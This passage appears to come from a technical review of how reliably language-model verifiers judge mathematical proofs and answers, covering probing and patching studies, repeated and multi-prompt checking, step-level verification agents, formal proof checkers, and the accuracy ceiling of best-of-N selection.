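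Training a probe on all the solutions, including those that fooled the model, avoids this problem. For GPT-oss-20B, this probe was still near chance on the solutions that had fooled the model. But the results differed by type of flaw. The probe was 84% accurate on shuffled solutions, while the model rejected only 23% of them. On missing premises, the probe and the model were about equally accurate, at 66% and 68%. So the activations seem to clearly reflect shuffled steps, without the model using this information in its verdict. However, the probe may only be detecting the unusual order, which the model may not represent as a flaw. More generally, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and can miss information that a more complex classifier might find.

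### Changing the answer inside a model

Causal patching tests whether a model uses a piece of information. The experimenter runs the model on two versions of a text, copies the activations at one place from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes.

Sun and colleagues took VAIR solutions that a model had wrongly judged correct and made copies with the final answer raised by one. They then ran the model on the original solution, but replaced its activations at the answer with those from the altered copy. The table shows how often this changed the verdict from correct to incorrect and, for comparison, the effect of altering the answer in the text.

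| Model | Answer altered in the text, % | Activations replaced in all layers, % | Activations replaced in one layer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5 | 80.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8 | 55.6 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3 | 85.6 | 44.1 |

The final answer clearly affected the verdict in all four models, and the effect was similar for every kind of flaw. But the altered answer is itself an error, so a verifier that had overlooked the original flaw would also reject the altered solution, even if it had no bias towards right answers. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B rejected a patched algebra solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, not because the solution lacked a derivation.

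Patching therefore shows that these models check the answer, but it doesn't show that a right answer makes them overlook or excuse a flaw. That second claim could be tested by counting how often the verifier names the original flaw when the answer is right, altered or hidden. Answer-checking also can't explain every failure, because 13% to 50% of the solutions still passed when the text gave a wrong answer.

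Syllogisms allow a cleaner test because a valid one can have a false conclusion if a premise is false. Sun and colleagues had no valid solutions with wrong answers to compare, since valid mathematical steps from true premises can't lead to a wrong answer. The syllogism "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is false. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested all four combinations of valid or invalid reasoning with true or false conclusions. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

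| | True conclusion, % | False conclusion, % |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syllogism | 100 | 61 |
| Invalid syllogism | 68 | 98 |

On average, the model was 35 percentage points more accurate when the truth of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. Writing out its reasoning first reduced this difference to 10 points.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared how models represent validity and truth. They subtracted the average activations for "invalid" verdicts from those for "valid" verdicts to get a validity direction in activation space, and they got a truth direction the same way from statements the model called true or false. In their two main models, these directions had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for two other yes-or-no judgments. Adding or subtracting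 the truth direction also reversed many validity verdicts.

This is better evidence than the patching results for the claim that models, at least those with up to 32 billion parameters, confuse a true conclusion with a valid argument. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the confusion comes from training texts, in which most valid arguments also have true premises.

### Fluent reasoning and wrong answers

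Reading the reasoning can also make a verifier worse at judging the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge short answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning that produced them. They report errors as shares of all answers. The table converts these into the percentages of wrong answers and of right answers that each judge accepted.

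| Author of answers | Judge | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Right accepted, answer only | Right accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 84 | 96 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 89 | 83 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 91 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23 | 91 | 74 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17 | 87 | 94 | 97 |
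| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 63 | 92 | 78 |

The weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted most wrong answers once it saw the reasoning. Tu, Ni and Bi say that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to catch errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on Qwen's answers rose from 76% to 84% when it saw the reasoning, but this was because Claude became stricter and 77% of those answers were wrong. Its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%.

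DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled strong judges too. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 88% to 55%, barely better than chance. These judges had to give a verdict immediately, so verifiers that reason first may be harder to mislead. Factual questions are also especially hard, because a judge that doesn't know a fact can't derive it from the reasoning.

To test the effect of fluency, Tu, Ni and Bi inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The answers didn't change, and 44.8% of them were right. The acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when GPT-4o was the judge, and from 24.4% to 1.0% when DeepSeek-V3.1 was. Putting the same statements at the end of the reasoning lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 39.2%. Making the statements false had no consistent further effect. Irrelevant statements can therefore lead a judge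 to reject an answer it would otherwise accept.

### Practical controls and their costs

Hiding the final answer is the control that takes the least work. The tester deletes the answer and any earlier line that reveals it, then asks whether the remaining steps are valid. The verifier can still solve the problem, but it has less to compare its own solution with. Because the deletion may leave a gap that leads the verifier to reject the solution, the tester should make the same deletion in valid solutions and check that the verifier still accepts them. This control doesn't work for proofs, because the conclusion is already in the problem.

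Changing the final answer is easy to automate but adds an error, so the tester learns little from a rejection unless the verifier must also name the first fatal step. The verifier should name the last line if only the answer is wrong, or the earlier step if the reasoning also has a fatal flaw. A verifier that names the last line in both cases has checked the answer but missed the flaw.

This requires test arguments in which an expert has marked the errors. Under the labelling rules of *AdvancedMathBench*, a good verifier should also mention the recoverable errors that come before the fatal one, but errors after it can't change the verdict. The tester also needs a rule for deciding when a reported location matches the marked one. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a language model to compare the errors a verifier reports with passages that mathematicians later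 corrected in their own papers. One rule accepts any location inside the corrected passage, while a stricter one requires the reported location to be at the same level of detail as the correction, such as the theorem as a whole. The paper's method beat its baseline by more under the stricter rule, so testers should choose a rule before they see the results. For a missing step, they should accept the line on either side of the gap.

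Grading the verifier's reasons against an expert's is a stricter test, and it lowered the scores on VerifierBench considerably. The main drawback is that an expert has to explain what is wrong with every invalid argument. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a less laborious method, in which a second model reviews the verifier's analysis for faults such as a right label with a wrong explanation. But without an expert's explanation to compare against, the second model may miss the same errors as the verifier.

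A verifier can also find the right flaw but underestimate its seriousness. Ma and colleagues found that their grader sometimes treated a false general claim as missing justification and gave partial credit to a proof whose whole method had failed. It is therefore worth recording whether a verifier missed the flaw, noticed but excused it, or rejected the argument because of it.

The verifier's stated reasons may not be the real ones, so the tester can also repair the step it named and submit the argument again. If the repaired argument is valid and the verifier still rejects it, the verdict probably didn't depend on that step alone. With matched pairs, the repaired version already exists, so the check takes only one more run.

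Another easy control is a prompt from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), which has the verifier quote a few sentences at a time and check them before moving on. This makes it harder to skip steps but makes the output longer. The prompt also includes an instruction to grade strictly, so a tester who uses it should check whether the verifier rejects more valid proofs.

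### When checking the answer is enough

Checking the answer is often a sensible shortcut. Tu, Ni and Bi point out that a judge asked whether an answer is right shouldn't reject it for flawed reasoning. The shortcut can even work well for judging validity. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attempts reach the right answer, 570 of them by valid reasoning. A verifier that solves every problem correctly and only compares answers accepts all 570 valid attempts and rejects 400 of the 430 invalid ones, for a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 93%.

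Reading the reasoning could make the verdicts worse. At the rates Sun and colleagues measured, GPT-5 would catch about 15 of the 30 invalid attempts with right answers. But it would also reject 19 to 54 of the valid attempts, so it would make more mistakes on these 600 attempts than the verifier that only compares answers.

The shortcut stops working on attempts already filtered by their answers. If only the 600 attempts with right answers remain, the same answer-checking verifier accepts all of them. Its TNR falls from 93% to zero because the answers no longer distinguish valid attempts from invalid ones.

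Comparing answers is also unreliable when right answers are easy to reach by luck. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 40% right, half of them by guessing. Comparing answers also leads to the wrongful rejections that Zhou and colleagues found on problems the verifier can't solve.

For a proof of a stated theorem, comparing answers is no help at all, because every complete attempt ends with the same conclusion.

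## Making single verdicts more reliable

A method for improving a verifier may make it better at separating valid from invalid arguments, or only make it stricter. Along a fixed ROC curve, raising TNR (the share of invalid arguments rejected) always lowers TPR (the share of valid arguments accepted), so a method that raises one rate without lowering the other has improved separation. If one rate rises and the other falls, the result is ambiguous even when balanced accuracy goes up, because a very lenient verifier can gain balanced accuracy just by becoming stricter.

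### Checking the same proof several times

The easiest approach is to run the verifier several times and accept a proof only if every pass accepts it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, argue that this suits proofs better than a majority vote. An error in a hard proof is easy to overlook, so perhaps only a few passes will find it, and the other passes outvote them. If a verifier accepts a particular invalid proof 70% of the time, a majority of eleven passes will accept it 92% of the time, but all eleven will accept it only 2% of the time. On 300 olympiad proofs, Huang and colleagues found that majority voting changed almost nothing, while requiring every pass to accept kept improving results as they added passes.

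How much the rule helps depends on whether the passes make different mistakes. The table starts from a verifier that, in a single pass, accepts 95% of valid proofs (TPR 0.95) and 40% of invalid ones (FPR 0.4).

| | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Eight passes, all errors independent | 0.66 | 0.0007 | 0.83 |
| Eight passes, 30% of invalid proofs never caught | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
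| Eight passes, 30% of invalid proofs never caught and 5% of valid proofs always rejected | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

If the errors are independent, the verifier's acceptance rates after eight passes are 0.95⁸ = 0.66 for valid proofs and 0.4⁸ = 0.0007 for invalid ones. It now rejects a third of the valid proofs, but almost everything it accepts is valid.

In the third row, the verifier accepts 30% of the invalid proofs every time and each of the others one time in seven. Its single-pass FPR is 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4, so a test with one pass per proof doesn't distinguish it from the verifier in the row above. But eight passes lower the FPR only to 0.30, and two passes already lower it to 0.31, so the last six do little except reject valid proofs.

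*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a general theory of why repeated checks remove fewer and fewer errors. Each wrong answer has its own chance of passing a check, so the wrong answers that survive several checks are mostly the ones that were likely to pass from the start. Errors that the verifier never catches limit the share of accepted answers that are correct. If half the proofs are valid and the verifier never catches 30% of the invalid ones, then at most 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 77% of accepted proofs are valid, however many times the verifier checks them.

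Han also calculates a milder case, in which no error is completely invisible but some are much harder to catch than others. Half of the answers are right, and the verifier never rejects a right answer but misses 30% of errors on a single pass. Its verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five passes, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 0.2% if the verdicts were independent. After ten passes, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times the figure for independent verdicts.

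Extra passes can even do harm if valid proofs also differ in how reliably they pass, because each round then removes some of them. Han gives an example with a single-pass true positive rate of 0.67 and a false positive rate of 0.3. As passes are added, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises at first, then falls towards zero.

A tester can estimate the correlation between a verifier's errors by running it twice on each invalid proof. With an FPR of 0.4, both passes should accept 16% of the invalid proofs if the errors are independent, but 31% if the verifier always accepts 30% of them. The invalid proofs should come from the model whose work the verifier will check.

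Running the same verifier again can't fix an error it always makes, so Han recommends switching to a different model family, a different source of evidence, or a tool. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), four verifiers with independent blind spots cut the effective blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40 when any one of them could reject an answer. Real models' blind spots overlap more. Han cites a panel of nine leading judges from seven model families that supplied only about as much information as two independent votes.

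### Training a verifier and then running it eight times

*AdvancedMathBench* built an automatic marker for its own test of proof writing, based on the all-must-accept rule. For the verifier, it trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the most lenient verifiers on VerifierBench, by reinforcement learning on about 2,000 expert annotations. The reward depended on both the verdict and how well the verifier's reasons matched the expert's.

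Most of the proofs the experts annotated were invalid, which taught the verifier to reject proofs too often. To balance the data, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections. They added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 judged correct. Finally, they ran the trained verifier eight times on each proof. The table shows results in percent on 94 proofs kept out of training. Each stage after the first two builds on the one above it.

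| Stage | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained with reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Trained with reward for the reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Eight passes | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

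Adding more expert annotations mostly made the verifier stricter. Adding the repaired proofs then raised its TPR by 25 points and lowered its TNR by only 3. At that stage, the verifier beat the original model on both rates, so the training as a whole improved its ability to tell valid proofs from invalid ones. The complete pipeline also beat GPT-5.5-xhigh on both rates.

The eight passes lowered the TPR from 81.4% by two points and the FPR from 23% to 15%. Independent passes would have lowered the TPR to 19% and the FPR to almost zero, so the eight passes are strongly correlated. About two thirds of the invalid proofs that get past a single pass get past all eight. The correlation limits the benefit of repetition, but it also explains why the rule rejects so few additional valid proofs.

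The 94 proofs are a small sample, and the eight-point rise in TNR amounts to seven or eight proofs at most. The verifier may also have trained on other proofs of some of the same problems, so it might do worse on new theorems. The score of 82.1 is based only on verdicts, so it includes rejections made for the wrong reasons.

### Unstable verdicts and varied instructions

Repeating a check also shows how stable a verdict is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 tasks with two answers each. Each model chose the better answer 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of a model's choices differed from its majority choice for the task. On 28% of the tasks, more than a fifth differed. It took eleven choices for their majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50.

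These rates don't carry over directly to proofs. Yagubyan picked pairs of similar quality and randomized their order, so part of the instability comes from sensitivity to order. A stable majority shows only what the model usually decides, which may be wrong.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* measured the accuracy and self-consistency of six models on olympiad proofs. It collected three verdicts per proof from each model and defined self-consistency as the share of proofs on which all three agreed. The smaller open models were at most about 10 points behind the frontier models in balanced accuracy but up to 25 points behind in self-consistency. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two measures should be reported separately because a verifier that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent but catches no errors.

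In the same study, a strict instruction on its own raised the threshold for accepting a proof much too far. With one prompt that enforced strict step-by-step grading, most models accepted hardly any flawed proofs but also rejected many valid ones. The prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points.

Using several different prompts worked better. The researchers had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code rewrite a set of prompts until at least one of them led GPT-OSS-120B to the actual error in nearly every one of 140 flawed proofs. The final twelve prompts together caught all but three of the errors, while the strictest one alone caught 108. Verifiers often fill gaps in a proof without noticing, and one of the twelve prompts makes use of this by having the verifier try to repair the proof and reject it if the repair needs real changes.

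These prompts were too strict to serve as a verifier. Some of them rejected more than a third of the valid proofs, so rejecting a proof on any single objection would discard far too many valid ones. A second search therefore looked for the prompts and voting rule that gave the best balanced accuracy. The resulting system makes twelve calls, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialized prompts. One specialized prompt has the verifier write down what the problem requires, then what the proof establishes, and compare the two. Another has it list the conditions of every theorem the proof uses. The system accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it.

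This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0% on the ProofBench collection by Ma and colleagues. On another collection, the smaller models made fewer errors of both kinds, so they got better at telling valid proofs from flawed ones. GPT-OSS-120B then accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the valid ones. The prompt search also used proofs from that collection, so the ProofBench result is probably the fairer test.

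The variety of the prompts accounts for much of the gain. Running the best single prompt twelve times did worse, even when the voting threshold was chosen afterwards to suit the data. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Someone making twelve calls should therefore use most of them to ask different questions about the proof.

### Checking step by step

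A verifier can also use extra passes to check smaller pieces of the proof. Huang and colleagues check the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stop as soon as one pass finds an error, so a proof with an obvious error needs only one call. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, using up to seven checks lowered GPT-5-mini's TPR from 91.7% to 85.0% and raised its TNR from about 66% to 81.6%. Because TPR fell, some of the gain in TNR may come from the verifier being stricter.

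Some of the fall in TPR may come from errors in the human marking. Huang and colleagues reread 20 proofs that human markers had given full marks but GPT-5-mini had rejected. Ten contained a critical error that the markers had missed, six had only minor errors, and in four the objection was unfounded. For the weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were unfounded. But they reread only proofs that a verifier had rejected. Proofs that both the markers and the verifier accepted may also contain errors, and correcting those labels would lower the TNR.

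In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), an AI agent splits a proof into its smallest deductions and tries to write out each one in full. For each step, it lists what comes from the proof itself, what comes from outside sources, and what is routine. It must support every outside result with a proof or an exact citation. The agent marks a step as verified only when its expanded version is complete, and as flawed only when it can name a specific false statement or invalid inference. It then reconsiders each flaw in case the objection is only a quibble. It accepts the proof if it has verified every step, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five rounds.

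Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a challenge made up of research-level mathematics questions. Eleven of the proofs were valid and ten were invalid. A rejection counted only if the verifier also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 | Right in total, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
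| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent rejected all ten invalid proofs, including one that all three simpler methods had accepted. With so few proofs, though, the 95% interval for its TNR runs from 69% to 100%. It accepted 8 of the 11 valid proofs, which gives an interval from 39% to 94%. The three runs don't narrow these intervals, because they repeat the same proofs.

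The agent and the sentence-by-sentence method both judged 18 proofs correctly. The agent caught one more invalid proof but rejected one more valid one, so it seems to be stricter rather than more accurate. It improves more clearly on checking the whole proof at once, but reading one sentence at a time already achieves most of that improvement.

The three valid proofs that the agent rejected relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one, the experts assumed that a certain group was linear, as people in that field do. The agent flagged that the general definition doesn't guarantee linearity, and it did not supply the assumption. A user could reduce such rejections by listing the field's conventions with the proof.

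Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told only to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model's training data included public discussion of First Proof. If so, the same could be true of the other models, although Sun discarded and repeated runs that had references to First Proof in their logs. A test on unpublished proofs would show whether the elaborate procedure is worth using.

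### Training on many kinds of proof

Experts can annotate a few thousand proofs, but training may need many more. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled over 20,000 examples in *ProofVerifier*, mostly from olympiads and other competitions. They varied the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof, and how it was written. Some models wrote proofs from scratch, some reworded correct proofs, and some filled in key steps that the researchers had deleted.

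Three models judged each generated proof five times in total, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of source, model and method, and the researchers dropped any combination where people disagreed with the models too often. In the remaining combinations, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels. This took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand.

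Training raised accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs from 71.6% to 76.8% for the smallest model (8 billion parameters) and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the largest (32 billion). The next table shows how often the smallest model rejected the 97 invalid proofs, by type of error.

| Type of error | Share of invalid proofs, % | Rejected before training, % | Rejected after training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 15.5 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
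| Incomplete logic | 56.7 | 42.7 | 56.8 |
| Invented conclusion | 27.8 | 41.3 | 55.6 |

Weighting the rows by their shares gives a TNR of 44% before training and 57% after. Combined with the overall accuracy, this implies that the TPR stayed at about 90%. So training made the small model better at separating valid from invalid proofs, for all three types of error, but it still accepted more than 40% of the invalid ones.

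The gain from training depends partly on the style of the proof. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the test proofs in the style of an internet forum, a textbook or a research article, training raised the small model's accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.3 points, compared with 5.2 on the original versions. Their labeling method may also limit what the model can learn, because they excluded proofs on which the judges disagreed from the training set and labeled a flawed proof "valid" if all the judges missed its error.

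### Knowing which verdicts to doubt

Knowing which of a verifier's verdicts are likely to be wrong lets a person check those. The simplest sign of a likely error is disagreement within a panel of models, but it misses mistakes that all the models make.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, compute a risk score for each verdict of a panel that chooses between two options. The score combines up to three signals:

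- how close the panel's average preference is to an even split
- how uncertain each judge is, and how badly its confidence fits a prediction based on the other judges
- how much the preferences change when the answers swap places or the instructions change

Each signal becomes a percentile, z, relative to a reference set of cases that needs no correct labels. With all three signals available, the score is

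risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

In one case, three of five judges supported the majority verdict, and the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754. The risk was therefore 1 − (0.159 × 0.222 × 0.246)^(1/3) = 0.79, and the verdict was wrong. In another case, all the judges agreed, but their preferences were among the most sensitive to changes in presentation. The risk was 0.97, and that verdict was also wrong.

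Ba and colleagues tested the score on five collections of chat responses, factual claims and multiple-choice questions. The panels were wrong on 27% of the cases on average. They were wrong on 15% of the half with the lowest risk, but accepting only those verdicts leaves the other half for people to check. Accepting the 80% with the lowest risk improved accuracy by only 4.6 points, averaged over several ways of combining the judges' votes. A much simpler score, based only on how evenly the panel's average preference was split, did nearly as well, with errors on 17% of the half it rated safest.

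The risk score doesn't change any verdict, so it leaves the panel's TPR and TNR unchanged. It does rank errors better than chance, even where at least 80% of the judges agree. But if every judge confidently overlooks the same gap, in whatever form it appears, all three signals will be low. Nobody has yet shown how well the score works on proofs, where such shared oversights seem to be common.

A second model can also question the first before the user trusts its answer. In *Trust but Verify*, a prover splits its case for an answer into three to five claims, and a verifier challenges the weakest until it accepts the case, rejects it or runs out of turns. The user relies only on answers that the verifier accepts and the prover never changed. Unlike the prover-verifier games used in training, this method works with existing models and assumes an honest prover. The table gives results for 198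 graduate-level science questions.

| Method | Left undecided, % | Right among the rest, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 questions Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 84.2 |
| The same, with at least one challenge required | 35 | 89.9 |
| Eight answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 all agree | 28 | 91.5 |
| Haiku accepts after a challenge, and all eight answers agree | 46 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini questions GPT-5.4 | 57 | 97.6 |

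Requiring a challenge made the verifier stricter, so it left more answers undecided and was right more often about the rest. Agreement among eight answers did slightly better on both counts, but took eight calls per question instead of about six. The two methods make partly different mistakes. The verifier declined to accept eight of the twelve wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed. Using both therefore makes sense when a wrong answer is worse than a referral.

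The method needs a verifier that is competent in the subject. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's acceptance didn't indicate that an answer was correct. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, 59% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 31% of the others. Before using such a protocol on a new kind of question, a user should therefore check on a labelled sample that accepted answers are right more often than the others. Even then, acceptance means only that the verifier found nothing wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma would pass undetected if both the proposer and the verifier judged it correct.

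### Using a formal proof checker

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids most of these difficulties. Running it again gives the same result, and persuasive wording cannot change it. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) states that the guarantee holds relative to the formal statement and a trusted implementation of the checker. The checker does not establish whether the formal statement expresses what the user meant.

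Suppose someone translates the earlier claim, that if a and b are positive and a² > b², then a > b, into Lean but mistakenly writes that a is both positive and negative. Lean will accept a short proof, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether the original claim is true.

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, concludes that tests such as QEDBench measure the wrong thing. Miranda argues that once a theorem has a faithful formal statement, finding a formal proof is the tractable part, and Lean can check that proof automatically. A human or AI judge then only has to decide whether the formal theorem is the intended one. This is a much smaller task, since a statement and its definitions may fill one page when the proof fills fifty. The judge can still accept an unfaithful statement or reject a faithful one, so this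 task should be tested in the same way as proof verification, using matched pairs of a faithful statement and a copy with one condition altered.

The argument is convincing for theorems that people can already formalize, and that range is growing. Huang and colleagues defended informal checking in 2025 partly because formal proofs took so much computation, with one system using millions of tokens on a single competition problem. That objection has weakened now that several models score 100% on a test of formally verified proofs. Sun's more lasting reason is that advanced mathematics often relies on concepts missing from the existing formal libraries. Someone has to define them first, and each new definition may not mean what its author intended. Researchers also need to discard bad ideas while exploring, long before a formal proof would be worth the effort.

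A formal proof may also settle a different question from the one the user asked. If a model proves the theorem in Lean by a new route, the theorem is true, but the original argument may still be invalid. That is enough for a mathematician who only needs the theorem, but a teacher marking a student's proof already knows the theorem is true and needs a verdict on the steps. The formal version then has to follow the student's argument, and someone has to judge whether it does. If Lean rejects the formal version, the error may be in the translation rather than in the student's proof.

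Most research papers also can't be checked entirely in Lean, because they make empirical claims. Lean can check a derivation in a physics paper, but not whether the measurements support the conclusion or whether the sample was large enough. Authors and editors can still formalize what they can, starting with the lemma the paper depends on most, and reserve repeated verifier passes and human attention for the rest.

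## Using an imperfect verifier to choose among candidate solutions

To choose among candidate solutions, a verifier must be able to tell valid from invalid attempts at the same problem. A high AUROC pooled across problems doesn't guarantee this.

Two procedures are common. In rejection sampling, the model keeps making attempts until one scores above a set threshold, and the user takes that one. In best-of-N, the model makes N attempts and the user takes the one with the highest score, choosing at random between ties. Best-of-N uses a fixed amount of compute and its attempts can run at the same time, while the compute for rejection sampling depends on how soon an attempt passes the threshold.

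Best-of-N with two attempts shows why the within-problem AUROC matters. Suppose a share q of the model's attempts at a problem are valid. Both attempts are valid with probability q², and then either choice is fine. Exactly one is valid with probability 2q(1 − q), and the verifier then picks it with a probability equal to the within-problem AUROC. So

accuracy with two attempts = q² + 2q(1 − q) × AUROC

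If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being correct, picking the one of two attempts that the verifier scores higher gives a correct solution 30% of the time with an AUROC of 0.5, no better than a single attempt. This rises to 38% with an AUROC of 0.7 and 51% with a perfect verifier. With more than two attempts, the result depends on the shape of the ROC curve as well as the area under it.

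### The ceiling on accuracy

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derived how accurate both procedures can get. For rejection sampling the argument is short. An attempt is valid and passes the threshold with probability TPR × q, and it is invalid and passes with probability FPR × (1 − q). The first attempt that passes is therefore valid with probability

accuracy = TPR × q / (TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q))

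The average number of attempts is one divided by the denominator, so a stricter threshold costs more.

Only the ratio TPR/FPR affects the accuracy. Raising the threshold moves the verifier down its ROC curve towards the corner where both rates are zero. If the curve starts at zero, the ratio approaches the slope of the curve at that corner, s, and the accuracy approaches

ceiling = s × q / (s × q + 1 − q)

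Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N approaches the same ceiling as N grows.

Suppose s is 5, so that a valid attempt is five times as likely as an invalid one to get a top score. If q is 0.3, the ceiling is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.7), or about 68%. If q is 0.05, the ceiling is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.95), or about 21%. More attempts can't raise the ceiling, because they add valid and invalid top-scoring attempts in the same ratio as before. To reach 95%, the verifier would need an s of about 44 when q is 0.3 and 361 when q is 0.05.

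The ceiling disappears if some valid attempts score higher than every invalid one, so that the curve starts above zero. The user can then set the threshold above all the invalid attempts, but may need many attempts to find one that passes. If only 10% of valid attempts score that high and q is 0.05, it takes 200 attempts on average. A formal proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof has such a curve.

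If a verifier only accepts or rejects, or gives marks out of ten, its strictest threshold is to accept only attempts that get the top mark. At that threshold, s is the TPR divided by the FPR. Averaging several runs gives finer scores, but invalid attempts that get the top mark every time still limit s.

Measuring s on a single problem is hard because it depends on how often invalid attempts pass the threshold, which is rare. If 700 of 1,000 attempts are invalid and 1% of those pass, the FPR estimate depends on only seven passing attempts. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 2%, so the true s could be twice or half the estimate. A tester who only wants to know how far to trust the selected solutions can skip measuring s and have experts label a sample of the attempts that pass.

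The ceiling is probably lower on hard problems, because the generator produces fewer valid attempts and, as Zhou and colleagues found, verifiers accept a smaller share of them. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which the verifier rejected 49% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, which roughly halves TPR/FPR if the FPR stays the same.

### Why small trials mislead

Two hypothetical verifiers only accept or reject. The strict one has a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.1, and the lenient one has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5. Both have a balanced accuracy and an AUROC of 0.7. The table shows their best-of-N accuracy, in percent, on a problem where 30% of attempts are valid.

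| Attempts | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 38 | 38 |
| 4 | 50 | 43 |
| 8 | 61 | 44 |
| 16 | 67 | 44 |
| No limit | 68 | 44 |

With two attempts, the verifiers are equally good because they have the same AUROC. With many attempts, the strict verifier is 24 points better because its slope is 5, compared with 1.8 for the lenient one.

With rejection sampling, a small trial would even favour the wrong verifier, the lenient one. It reaches 44% accuracy after an average of 1.6 attempts, while the strict one reaches 68% after an average of 4.5. To limit the strict verifier to an average of 1.6 attempts, the user would have to accept some of the attempts it rejects, chosen at random, and its accuracy would then be 37%.

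Small and large budgets use different ends of the ROC curve. With a small budget, the threshold has to be loose, so the result depends on how well the verifier discards the worst attempts. With a large budget, only the highest-scoring attempts compete, so the verifier has to separate valid ones from the most convincing invalid ones. A verifier's ability to spot obvious blunders is weak evidence that it can do this.

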